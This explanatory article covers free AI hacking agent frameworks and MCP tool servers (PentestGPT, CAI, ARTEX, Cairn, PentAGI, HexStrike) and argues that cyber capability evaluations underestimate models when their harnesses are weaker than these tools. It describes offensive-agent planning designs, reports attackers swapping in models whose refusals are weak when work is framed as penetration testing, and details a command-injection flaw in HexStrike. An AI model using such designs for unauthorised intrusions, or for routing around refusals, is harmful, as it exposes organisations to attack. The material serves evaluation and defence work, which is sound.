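# Free AI hacking frameworks and tool servers as a minimum standard for testing models' cyber capabilities

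## What does it mean to test a model's hacking ability, and where do free tools come in?

Free AI hacking frameworks are downloadable programs that turn a general language model into a system for breaking into computers. Their stated purpose is usually penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Attackers can also download them, and a good number did during 2026. AI companies and government institutes test new models for hacking ability with software they choose themselves. If that software is weaker than the free frameworks, the test can make a model look safer than it will be when attackers use it.

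A test of a model's hacking ability is usually called a dangerous capability evaluation, meaning a test of whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates several kinds. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers use every available aid to find the most a model can do, typically before its developer has added safeguards. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. For hacking, testers rely heavily on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), exercises that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string. Scoring is simple because testers only have to check whether the model retrieved the string.

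Test results help developers decide how to safeguard and release a model. Large developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists further assessment, stronger safeguards, and limits on development and release as possible responses when a model reaches one. The wording differs by company, but most cyber thresholds concern two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and running a whole attack without human help. If a test underestimates these abilities, a developer may release a model with too little protection. That mistake is hardest to undo for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. Overestimating the abilities can also do harm, because unnecessary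 restrictions can limit defenders who use the same abilities to find and patch flaws.

### What a score measures

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness (many sources say "scaffold"), which is software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model then acts as an agent, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. A test always measures the whole combination of model, harness, tools, budget and number of attempts.

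A plain agent is a general coding agent with a shell, where it can type commands, and nothing built specifically for hacking. An agent framework is a downloadable harness built for hacking, with its own planning, roles, memory or tools. A tool server only provides tools, such as a network scanner, to any compatible model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model's host program find and call outside tools. The harness that connects to the server still runs the loop and handles the planning.

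The choice of harness can determine whether a model appears to need extra safeguards. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 CTFs, having decided beforehand to add safeguards if it solves at least half. In harness A, the model sees only the first lines of each command's output and must stop after 30 steps. It solves 6 tasks, or 30%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. Somebody else then tests the same model in harness B, which keeps notes on what the model has tried and allows 300 steps. There it solves 11 tasks, or 55%, which is above the developer's threshold.

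The number of attempts also affects the score. If harness A is run three times, the model may solve 6 of the 20 tasks each time but not the same 6, so that it solves 10 at least once. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, here 30%, and pass@k is the share solved in at least one of *k* attempts, so pass@3 is 50%. If the model solves a task with probability *p* in each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 67% for five attempts with *p* at 0.2. Over a whole task set, the gain is usually smaller than the average *p* would suggest, because some tasks are beyond the model no matter how often it tries.

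In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) of Kroda Labs ran GPT-5 in three free, plain agents on the 104 web-hacking tasks of the XBOW benchmark, with a cap of $0.75 per task. On the first pass, the model solved 70 tasks in Codex, 58 in Pi and 57 in OpenCode. It solved 70 again on a second pass in Codex, but 22 tasks changed between solved and unsolved, and it solved 81 different tasks across the two passes. Part of the gap between agents arose because Codex was more persistent. It spent about 2.3 times as much per pass, while the other two stopped exploring earlier on many tasks that they failed. Codex is also designed mainly for OpenAI's models, which may have favoured it here. Whatever the causes, an evaluator who happened to pick Pi would have published a score of 58, 12 tasks below the first Codex result.

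A larger budget can raise a model's score even when the harness stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. AISI measures these in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which an ordinary criminal could easily afford. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a function of compute, so if the score is still rising when the tester stops, the reported figure is a lower bound. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours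 of skilled human work to 14.

A higher token limit doesn't always help, though. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that several national AI institutes ran on two unnamed models. Gains levelled off before 1 million tokens. One model hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of CTFs, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its score. Its transcripts often show it restating a plan that had already failed. These results are probably compatible with AISI's, since AISI saw newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, but they do mean that hitting a limit is weak evidence of hidden ability. Repeated attempts looked more promising. On InterCode, an easier set of 79 CTFs, one model solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 49%. Seah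 and colleagues suggest using pass@k in future rounds.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include better prompts, access to a command line, choosing the best of several attempts, and teams of agents that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under-elicitation means that a model scores lower than it could with a better harness, more attempts or more compute. The developer's 30% in the invented case is an example. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had already aimed to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of enhancement, rather than what it can do unmodified.

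*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states formally that a measured rate describes a whole set-up, not the model alone. The rate also depends on how the tester elicits and scores the answers, which threat the test assumes and how the tester draws the samples, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". This seems especially true of low scores, because either the model or the harness could have fallen short, while a high score proves that at least one set-up works.

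### How free tools entered the picture

PentestGPT, which appeared in 2023, could reason about an attack but needed a person to type the commands and report back what happened. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, trace the path from there to agents that act for themselves, and count 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. The 2025 entries include the open-source framework Cybersecurity AI (CAI) and PentestMCP, which gives models security tools through MCP. Misuse was visible by early 2026: SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* relays a finding that 21 internet addresses had run CyberStrikeAI, a free platform with more than 100 tools, between 20 January and 26 February. Another framework, ARTEX, came out in July, and on 13 November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing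 Framework* (2026) warned of its use against organisations worldwide. The US cyber defence agency followed on 30 November with CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" here just means artificial intelligence; an executive order prescribes the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

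The most important detail for evaluators in the FBI's November notice is that ARTEX contains no model. Its user connects one from outside, and the notice lists leading commercial models as well as open and Chinese ones among those it works with. A developer about to release a model can therefore expect somebody to try it in software of this kind, whatever harness the developer used in its own tests. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who says that open-weight models are nearing the level of the best and that their combination with tools like ARTEX and Cairn is hitting organisations hard.

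### Public baseline, counterfactual baseline and upper limit

The public baseline is the best result anyone could get from a given model on a given task set with free, downloadable software at a stated budget. Write *S*(*M*, *h*) for the score of model *M* in harness *h*, with tasks, budget and number of attempts held fixed, and *F* for the set of free harnesses. The public baseline is then

$$B(M) = \max_{h \in F} S(M, h).$$

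Nobody can try every member of *F*, so any published figure is only a lower bound on *B*. Dhakal and colleagues' results imply that *B* is at least 70 of 104 for GPT-5 at one attempt and $0.75 per task. That score came from a coding agent with no features built for hacking, so the public baseline for a particular model may come from a plain harness rather than the best-known hacking framework.

This differs from the counterfactual baseline used in uplift studies, which is what attackers could already do without the model in question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) takes little or no use of AI as its reference point and estimates how much AI raises the risk. The research institute RAND ran an uplift study with human participants, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, and found no statistically significant effect. A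 later RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, concludes that by April 2026 AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

A counterfactual baseline also needs a date. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an OpenAI threshold for biological and chemical threats that compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, has no date and requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". A fixed date keeps the baseline constant but may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. If the baseline moves, each release can seem harmless compared with the last while the total danger grows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*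 (2025) calls this problem "risk creep" and leaves it unresolved.

Free frameworks make the confusion worse because they enter both measures. A framework helps set the public baseline when connected to the new model, and is part of what attackers can already do when connected to an older open-weight model. In an invented example, a framework brings an old model to 40% on a task set and the new model to 60%. An evaluator who runs the new model in a weak harness, gets 30% and compares that with the 40% will conclude that the new model adds nothing, although it scores 20 points higher than the old one when both use the framework. The fact that attackers already have these tools therefore, if anything, obliges evaluators to test both models with them rather than leave them out.

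The upper limit is the most that a well-funded attacker could get from the model with private harnesses, extra training and far more compute. It can't be lower than the public baseline, since that attacker can also use free software, and it may be much higher. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, criticize most audits for ignoring an attacker's freedom to improve an agent. Their summary, Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, reports a gain of over 40% on a CTF set for less than $36 of computing time. The methods they studied include revising prompts after failures, training the model on its own successes and retrying. Retrying works best where actions have no lasting effects. This is true of a CTF but often not of a live company network, where a failed attempt can lock an account or alert a defender, so the gain may well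 be smaller outside the laboratory.

How close an evaluator should try to get to the upper limit depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. The Frontier Model Forum advises against assuming that attackers have unlimited resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their elicitation matches that of likely attackers. It gives 75% to a framework that promises to scale elicitation effort to attackers' resources, and asks for more detail on what those resources are. Free software is the resource evaluators can most safely assume attackers have, since anyone with an internet connection can get it.

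This raises the question of whether a minimum standard should require an evaluator's harness to perform at least as well as the free frameworks an attacker can download. An evaluator could meet that standard without running ARTEX or PentAGI if its own harness got results at least as good from the same model on the same tasks with the same budget. Even then, a CTF score would miss part of what worries defenders. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers use the same techniques faster and at larger scale, but a count of solved tasks doesn't measure how fast an agent worked or how many targets it could have attacked at once.

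## How do the free hacking agent frameworks work?

The free frameworks differ in how they plan, what they store between steps, how many agents they run and how much work they leave to a person. PentestGPT alone illustrates most of these differences, because its developers have rebuilt it several times since 2023.

### The original PentestGPT

The first design grew out of an experiment that used no framework. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 13 practice machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms for learning hacking, and divided the known solutions into 182 sub-tasks. Certified penetration testers typed whatever a chatbot suggested and reported the results back to it. They were told not to correct its mistakes. GPT-4 broke into 5 of the 13 machines and completed 95 sub-tasks, while GPT-3.5 broke into 1 and completed 42.

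The models were good at single steps, such as running a scanner and reading its output, but they lost track of the overall task. The most common problem, in 74 of 195 failed trials, was that the model no longer had an earlier result in its context. GPT-4 could take in at most 32,000 tokens at the time, and a single tool could produce thousands. The models also focused on whatever had come up last in the conversation. Breaking into one machine required using two services together. The model on its own found that it could upload files through the first service but never connected this with the second.

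Deng and colleagues' remedy was a task tree, an outline of the whole test. Formally, it is a pair (*N*, *A*), where *N* is a set of nodes in a tree and *A* gives each node its attributes, such as a status. Written out as an indented list, the tree might show that a port scan is finished and found three services, that one attack on the first has failed, and that two checks on the third remain. This is far shorter than a transcript, so all of it can stay in the model's context at every step. It also puts old leads next to new ones, which should make the model less likely to favour the latest.

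PentestGPT splits the work among three separate sessions with a model. The reasoning session updates the tree after each result. PentestGPT then checks that only the lowest entries have changed, because a single command shouldn't alter the overall plan. If anything else has changed, the session must redo the update. It then lists the open sub-tasks and picks the one most likely to lead to a break-in. The generation session starts afresh for each sub-task, expands it into steps and turns these into exact commands. The parsing session shortens tool output, web pages and source code before they reach the other two sessions. A person types the commands, pastes in the results, and can question or edit the tree.

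The tree seems to have mattered more than the other parts. Switching off the parsing session hurt performance slightly, but without the reasoning session, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version and did worse than GPT-4 with no framework. This drop probably exaggerates the tree's value, because the generation session kept running and its extra text cluttered the conversation.

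PentestGPT's website still displays its best-known result, a 228.6% gain in task completion over GPT-3.5. This figure seems to combine the effect of the framework with that of a better model. GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks, and a 228.6% increase would bring that to 138, which fits PentestGPT running on GPT-4. Deng and colleagues report a 58.6% gain over GPT-4 alone, which implies that GPT-4 completed 87 sub-tasks, but their table lists 95, which would make the gain about 45%. PentestGPT on GPT-4 solved 6 of the 7 easy machines and 2 of the 4 medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved 4 easy machines and 1 medium one. These results are mainly of historical interest because the developers measured them themselves, on models that are now long out of date.

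Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten newer HackTheBox machines, with five attempts at each. They counted a machine as solved if any attempt succeeded, so PentestGPT solved 5 of the 10, although only 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that human intelligence played some part in PentestGPT's success, but that nobody knows how large a part. It cites a demonstration in which the developer worked out for himself that a firewall was making a tool fail.

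### The 2026 version

The current release of PentestGPT no longer needs anyone to type the commands, and Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* notes that there is no human in the loop. The tool runs Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, through fixed stages. In a CTF, the stages are reconnaissance (finding out what the target runs), exploitation (using a weakness to get in) and a written walkthrough. In a penetration test, they are asset discovery, vulnerability identification and a report. Each stage passes its findings to the next.

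Claude Code and Codex already have a shell and a loop, so this version of PentestGPT is a fairly thin layer on top of a plain agent. It adds the order of the stages, instructions for each, and sessions that the user can save and resume. The stages only work with these two coding agents, whereas the old task-tree version, still available as a "legacy" mode, accepts models from seven providers and models on the user's own computer.

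The stages may not help. In a small test in PentestGPT's development log, *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*, four models each tried ten targets. They succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts with the stages and 22 of 40 when a single agent got the same guidance all at once.

The newest agent from PentestGPT replaces the stages with a supervisor and an executor. A new supervisor session reads the state of the test from a database and picks one task, which a new executor session carries out. The program checks the executor's evidence against the record of the run before saving the result. If the process stops halfway, the program can recover the unfinished task from the database. The generation session in the 2023 version also started afresh each time, but the new agent can continue the whole test without a long conversation. The developers support using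 the agent only in isolated, disposable environments that contain authorised targets, but users can ignore this condition.

### PentestGPT V2 and the estimation of difficulty

PentestGPT V2 is a research system from an overlapping team, with a much more elaborate planner. Before building it, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read the records of 200 failed runs by five earlier frameworks. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, such as when an agent had the right idea but got the command wrong, and the other 58% to poor planning. For example, an agent might forget a password it had found, commit too early to one route, or keep exploring without ever attacking.

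The team argues that much of the earlier engineering, including PentestGPT's own summaries, only made up for the short memories of 2023 models. They expect planning failures to last longer because an agent can't tell whether a route has 3 steps left or 30. This is plausible, but their tests stop at GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger models may have become better at judging how many steps remain.

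V2 addresses the first group of failures with typed interfaces to 38 security tools. A typed interface specifies the inputs a tool accepts, the form of its results, and what must be true before and after it runs. The software can therefore reject a malformed command before running it and give the model a structured record instead of raw text. Ready-made "skills" combine several tools and switch to an alternative when one fails. A searchable library supplies documentation when the agent encounters an unfamiliar service.

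For planning, V2 calculates a difficulty index for each branch of its attack tree:

$$\mathrm{TDI} = 0.3\,\hat{H} + 0.3\,(1 - E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1 - S)$$

*Ĥ* is the model's estimate of the number of steps left, scaled so that the shortest open route gets 0 and the longest gets 1. *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for a working password or a verified exploit. *C* is the share of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) already in use, and *S* is the success rate on the branch so far. The agent attacks if the overall score is below 0.3 and goes back to gathering information if it is above 0.6. In between, the software asks the model to choose.

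Suppose a branch rests on a plausible guess (*E* = 0.5), the agent hasn't tried anything on it yet (*S* = 0.5), the context window is 20% full, and the route looks about average in length (*Ĥ* = 0.5). The index is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.44, so the model decides. After three failures, *S* drops to 0.2. If the route now also looks like the longest and the context is 30% full, the index rises to 0.67 and the agent starts looking around again. The formula uses only relative lengths because, in a pilot test, the model's estimates of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but it ranked routes fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71).

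The index also enters the rule for choosing which branch to work on next. V2 picks the branch *n* with the highest value of

$$\phi(n) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_n}} - 0.5\,\mathrm{TDI}(n)$$

where *φ*(*n*) is the branch's promise, an estimate of how likely it is to succeed, *N* is the number of actions so far and *N<sub>n</sub>* is the number spent on that branch. The middle term favours branches that the agent has neglected. After 20 actions, it is worth 0.63 to a branch that has had 15 of them and 1.73 to one that has had 2. A failed action lowers the promise of its branch, for example from 0.60 to 0.45. Once a branch has had three attempts and its index stays above 0.8, V2 drops it, though a newly found password can bring it back.

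V2 stores its memory outside the conversation, in a database of machines, services, passwords, open connections and weaknesses. It gives the model only the entries relevant to the current branch. It compresses older material as the context window approaches 40% full, because accuracy in the developers' tests fell from 94% at 40% full to 78% at 60% full.

These changes make the agent try more routes and leave each one sooner. On the 13 machines from 2023, V2 explored an average of 7.8 branches and went 5.1 steps down a route before changing course, compared with 3.2 branches and 12.4 steps for the original. On one machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a scrambled password, while V2 gave up on cracking it and found a way round it.

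V2 can also give up on the right route too early. The one machine of the 13 that V2 never solved used a communication protocol with no public documentation, and V2 dropped the right route after three failures. A route that is hard because it's new gets the same high index as one that leads nowhere. The developers' best score for V2 on the XBOW web tasks, 91%, is therefore mostly evidence about known kinds of attack.

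### CAI

Cybersecurity AI (CAI), from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, relies on a set of specialist agents. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, some of whom had also worked on PentestGPT, describe six parts:

- Agents are models with instructions for a particular role, such as attacking a network, hunting for flaws in websites or defending a system.
- Tools let agents run commands, search the web and work with code.
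- Handoffs pass control from one agent to another.
- Patterns set how a group of agents works together.
- Turns are rounds of reasoning and tool use, which end when the agent sees nothing more to do or a person steps in.
- Human oversight lets the user interrupt at any moment with a keystroke and redirect the agent.

The list has no separate guardrail to block dangerous commands, so in this description the main safeguard is the person watching. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless put CAI at the top of their own four-level scale of autonomy. At level 1, a person does everything with conventional tools. At level 2, where they put the original PentestGPT, a model helps to plan. Level 3 adds scanning and exploitation, and at level 4 the software also applies countermeasures. In the same paper they call fully autonomous systems premature, and *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes level 4 only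 as an aim, with a human supervisor. The scale therefore seems to show which phases the software can attempt by itself rather than how reliably it completes them.

CAI's developers compared it with the best human player on each of 54 CTF exercises and report that CAI was 11 times faster overall and 156 times cheaper. The speed figure needs caution because it compares total times across all the exercises, and three of the seven categories (reverse engineering, forensics and robotics) account for 88% of the human total. Without them, CAI's lead shrinks to about 1.4 times. Almost all the human time in reverse engineering seems to come from one very easy exercise, for which the developers list 417,540 seconds (nearly five days) for the first human solution and 19 seconds for CAI. The human time probably includes long stretches when nobody was trying.

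The way the developers selected results also favours CAI. They report pass@1, but for each exercise they chose the combination of model and agent pattern that had performed best, so the score is closer to the best of several attempts than to the result of a single one.

CAI did worse on complete HackTheBox machines, where players race to be first. The fastest human beat it on 10 of 11, and CAI took about 1.7 times as long in total. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider these machines the more realistic benchmark because people play them more competitively. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that CAI matched or exceeded human speed but not human strategic reasoning.

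Another CAI experiment gave seven models the same simple prompt and one tool, a Linux command line, on 23 CTFs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, GPT-4o solved 11 and the smallest Qwen model solved 8. Since the harness was the same, most of this difference presumably comes from the models rather than from CAI.

Competitions run by outside organisers are better evidence than the developers' own comparisons, although the developers still wrote the accounts of them. In an "AI vs Human" contest run by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges with minimal supervision. It came first among the AI teams and in the top 20 overall. In a larger contest with 8,129 teams, CAI was 22nd when its operators switched it off after three hours, and it finished 859th.

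The developers also claim that CAI lets non-professionals find significant flaws at rates comparable to experts, but the evidence is thin. In one week, a group that included people with no security background submitted six findings to companies that invite such reports. The listed responses include two duplicates, one rejection, one "informative" and only one acknowledgement. Professionals submitted four findings, of which three were still awaiting a response and one was out of scope.

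### ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

The frameworks that became known through intrusions in 2026 use many of the same ideas and make it easier to run several agents at once. In ARTEX, the user states a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands with little further input. The user can follow and control the work from a console. According to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 such consoles open to the internet by early November.

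ARTEX lets users choose the model, so if a commercial model refuses a request, they can connect a different one and keep the rest of the set-up. The copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled mostly ran DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

Cairn works in much the same way. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes a system that takes a target and an objective, then coordinates agents to investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. Snorre, of the security company NorForge, found more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably in malicious use and a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate tests. Exposed panels are unusually good evidence of how people use a framework in practice, because they show how operators choose targets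 and direct their agents. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also analysed Cairn in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).

PentAGI, an open-source project from VXControl, divides the work more explicitly. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator that receives the goal and directs three specialist agents. A researcher gathers information and looks up known vulnerabilities, a developer plans the attack, and an executor runs the commands in containers isolated from the rest of the computer. PentAGI breaks the work down into flows, tasks, subtasks and actions, which resembles PentestGPT's task tree, but it gives different kinds of work to different agents.

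CyberStrikeAI's most visible addition is its large collection of tools. The tool server HexStrike AI also offers a large collection, but without a planner.

Running agents in parallel saves time and allows more attempts in the same number of hours, but the agents need to share what they find. A password that one agent discovers on a website might open a server that another agent is testing, and without a shared record the second agent would keep looking for a way in.

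### One run on a practice target

Suppose a user points a framework at a practice machine and asks it to retrieve a hidden string. The framework assembles the first prompt from the goal, the rules and a list of tools. A test usually begins with finding out what the machine runs, so the model outputs a request for a scan. The framework runs the scanner, shortens the output and records two services, a website and a remote login.

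The model now suggests either looking for a flaw in the website or guessing the login password. It ranks guessing first because that would be quick if it worked. The framework saves both options and tries the first few guesses, which all fail.

A plain agent might keep guessing, since the failed guesses now fill the most recent part of its conversation, or it might change course unprompted, as a strong model often would. The frameworks are designed to make that change of course more reliable. In the original PentestGPT, the reasoning session works from a task tree that still includes the untouched website. In V2, the difficulty index of the login route rises, and the selection rule increasingly favours the website. In CAI, one agent can hand over to another that specialises in web attacks, or the user can interrupt.

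On the website, the agent finds an old settings file containing a password. The model has to recognise that the password could be useful. The framework stores it and can show it to the model again much later, when the original output is no longer in the model's context. The model connects the password with the login service and proposes a new plan. The framework runs the command and the login works. The agent retrieves the string and the run ends.

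The framework's records were useful only because the model recognised the password. Without them, the model could still have lost track of it 50 steps later. How much a framework adds therefore depends on how well the model can already keep track of a long task, which varies a lot between models.

| Framework | Planner | Memory | Agents | Human role | Model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2023 design | Model updates a task tree | Task tree | One model role in each of three sessions | Types commands, can edit the tree | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at first, now seven providers or local models |
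| PentestGPT, staged version | Fixed stages | Findings from earlier stages, saved sessions | One coding agent | Sets the target | Claude Code or Codex |
| PentestGPT, newest agent | Supervisor picks one task at a time | Database | Supervisor and executor | Supplies an authorised target | — |
| PentestGPT V2 | Difficulty index and tree search | Database and attack tree | One | Sets the target | Tested with GPT, Claude and Gemini models |
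| CAI | Specialist agents in set patterns | Separate for each exercise in the developers' tests | One or several | Supervises, can interrupt | Commercial or open-weight |
| ARTEX | Agents turn a stated goal into commands | — | Several | Sets the goal | Commercial or open-weight |
| Cairn | Coordinated agents pursue an objective | — | Several | Sets the target and objective | — |
| PentAGI | Orchestrator divides work into tasks and subtasks | — | Four | Gives minimal direction | — |

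## How does a tool server let any model run hacking tools?

A tool server provides a standard way to connect tools to the program that runs the model, and that program handles the planning. Developers could already write code to link a model to a network scanner, but that code might work with only one model and one scanner. Under MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, a single server works with every compatible program and so with almost any model.

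### A tool call, step by step

MCP has three roles. The host is the program that runs the model, such as a coding agent or a desktop chat application. The server offers tools. The client is a connector inside the host that communicates with only one server, so a host that uses three servers has three clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) requires that the full conversation stay with the host and that each server receive only the information it needs.

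Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates a call with a weather service:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns one entry, which contains the tool's name (`get_weather`), a short description and a schema. The schema specifies the inputs, here a required piece of text called `location`.
2. The host adds this entry to the model's context, next to the user's question about the weather in New York.
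3. The model decides that the tool would help, and outputs a request with the tool's name and the location "New York".
4. The client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool.
5. The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

The model only has to read tool descriptions and write a request in the right format, so the same server can work with a leading commercial model or a small one on a laptop. The steps are the same if the tool is a port scanner and the input is a network address.

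If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a protocol error and probably can't do much about it. If the tool exists but rejects the input, for example because a departure date is in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to try again. The specification also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so an attacker can choose a host that runs calls without approval.

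A July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the largest since launch, made the protocol stateless, so each request has to make sense by itself. A server that needs to keep something open between calls, such as a database transaction, gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. In a long penetration test, the model could lose track of an identifier or a password, so the host still needs some kind of memory.

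### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is a free tool server for hacking. By November 2025, it had about 5,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest. Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, offers it as the package *hexstrike-ai*, whose page lists two programs. One handles MCP and forwards each request to the other, which runs the tools. The package takes up only 2.75 MB because it mostly contains the code that calls scanners, password crackers and other security programs, not the programs themselves.

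SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a more ambitious description from the security company Check Point. Check Point describes the server as an "orchestration brain" with more than a dozen specialised agents, a layer that turns plain language into technical steps, and logic for retrying failed operations. The project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, also lists a decision engine that selects tools, adjusts their settings and looks for chains of attacks.

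The server's decision engine and "agents" are probably fixed rules rather than a second AI, because the Kali package doesn't depend on any library for running a language model, although the server could in principle contact one over the web. The connected model can query the engine for tools that suit a target, and can ignore the answer. The model still has to set the direction of the attack, interpret the results, notice that a password from one tool might work in another, and decide when to give up.

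Sources disagree about whether HexStrike has 127 tools or more than 150. The larger figure seems to count functions and the smaller one supported programs, some of which may have no function of their own. PolicyLayer's *Hexstrike Ai MCP server* lists exactly 150 functions but names only about 80 separate security programs. About 20 functions only do housekeeping, such as clearing a cache or pausing a process. Most of the other extra functions are ready-made workflows, analysis functions and second functions for the same program.

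A model can probably still use those programs, because one of the 150 functions runs any command on the server's computer and another runs Python code. HexStrike therefore includes a shell, so it is hard to say how much its other functions add.

### The CyLab trial

In *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*, Debatty (2026) describes trying HexStrike for CyLab, a Belgian research laboratory. He connected it to a desktop client called 5ire. The documentation listed 127 tools, but only 73 were available on his Kali machine, even after he had installed extra ones.

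Debatty calls the results inconclusive. HexStrike gave some programs the wrong arguments, so they failed completely. Other wrong arguments led it to scan something outside the scope of the test, which is a serious problem for a tester allowed to examine only one system. Some tools timed out, and 5ire hung during longer tests of anything larger than a toy web application. The last change to the code, on 20 September 2025, was almost a year old. He concludes that HexStrike is too unreliable for professional use.

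This was one person's informal trial, with no count of successes and failures. Debatty doesn't say in his text which model he used, and a better one might have given the tools better arguments. Some of the timeouts may have come from the client, or from HexStrike's default limit of 300 seconds per request, which a thorough scan can easily exceed.

Even so, the wrong arguments point to a general weakness of tool servers, which is that the code for each tool has to match the options of an outside program, and somebody has to update it when that program changes. A capable model working in a shell can read the error message, look up the program's help page and correct the command, but in HexStrike it can correct only the inputs that the function exposes, unless it switches to the function that runs any command. A model's low score with HexStrike could therefore easily be caused by outdated code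 in the server.

### Security risks for the user

*CVE-2025-35028* (2025), from the security research group AHA!, describes a flaw in HexStrike itself. The server doesn't check the arguments it receives, so somebody can add a second command to an ordinary tool request and HexStrike will run it, typically with full control of the computer. AHA! estimates the severity at 9.1 out of 10, assuming the default setting, in which the server requires no login. The group told the developer on 1 October 2025 and published the flaw on 30 November. If the last code change was on 20 September, as Debatty found, the project's own copy still had the flaw a year later.

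The flaw's importance depends on the set-up. AHA! considers it normal for the server to be reachable over a network, but the Kali version accepts connections only from the same computer by default. The flaw gives little extra to anyone who can reach an unprotected HexStrike server, because they can already use the function that runs any command. It probably matters more to users who have blocked that function and think they have restricted the model to a scanner.

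HexStrike isn't unusual in this respect. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Across 640 confirmed servers, 687 tools could run shell commands without any access controls. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 open-source projects and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. These surveys cover MCP servers of every kind, so they don't show whether hacking servers are better or worse than average.

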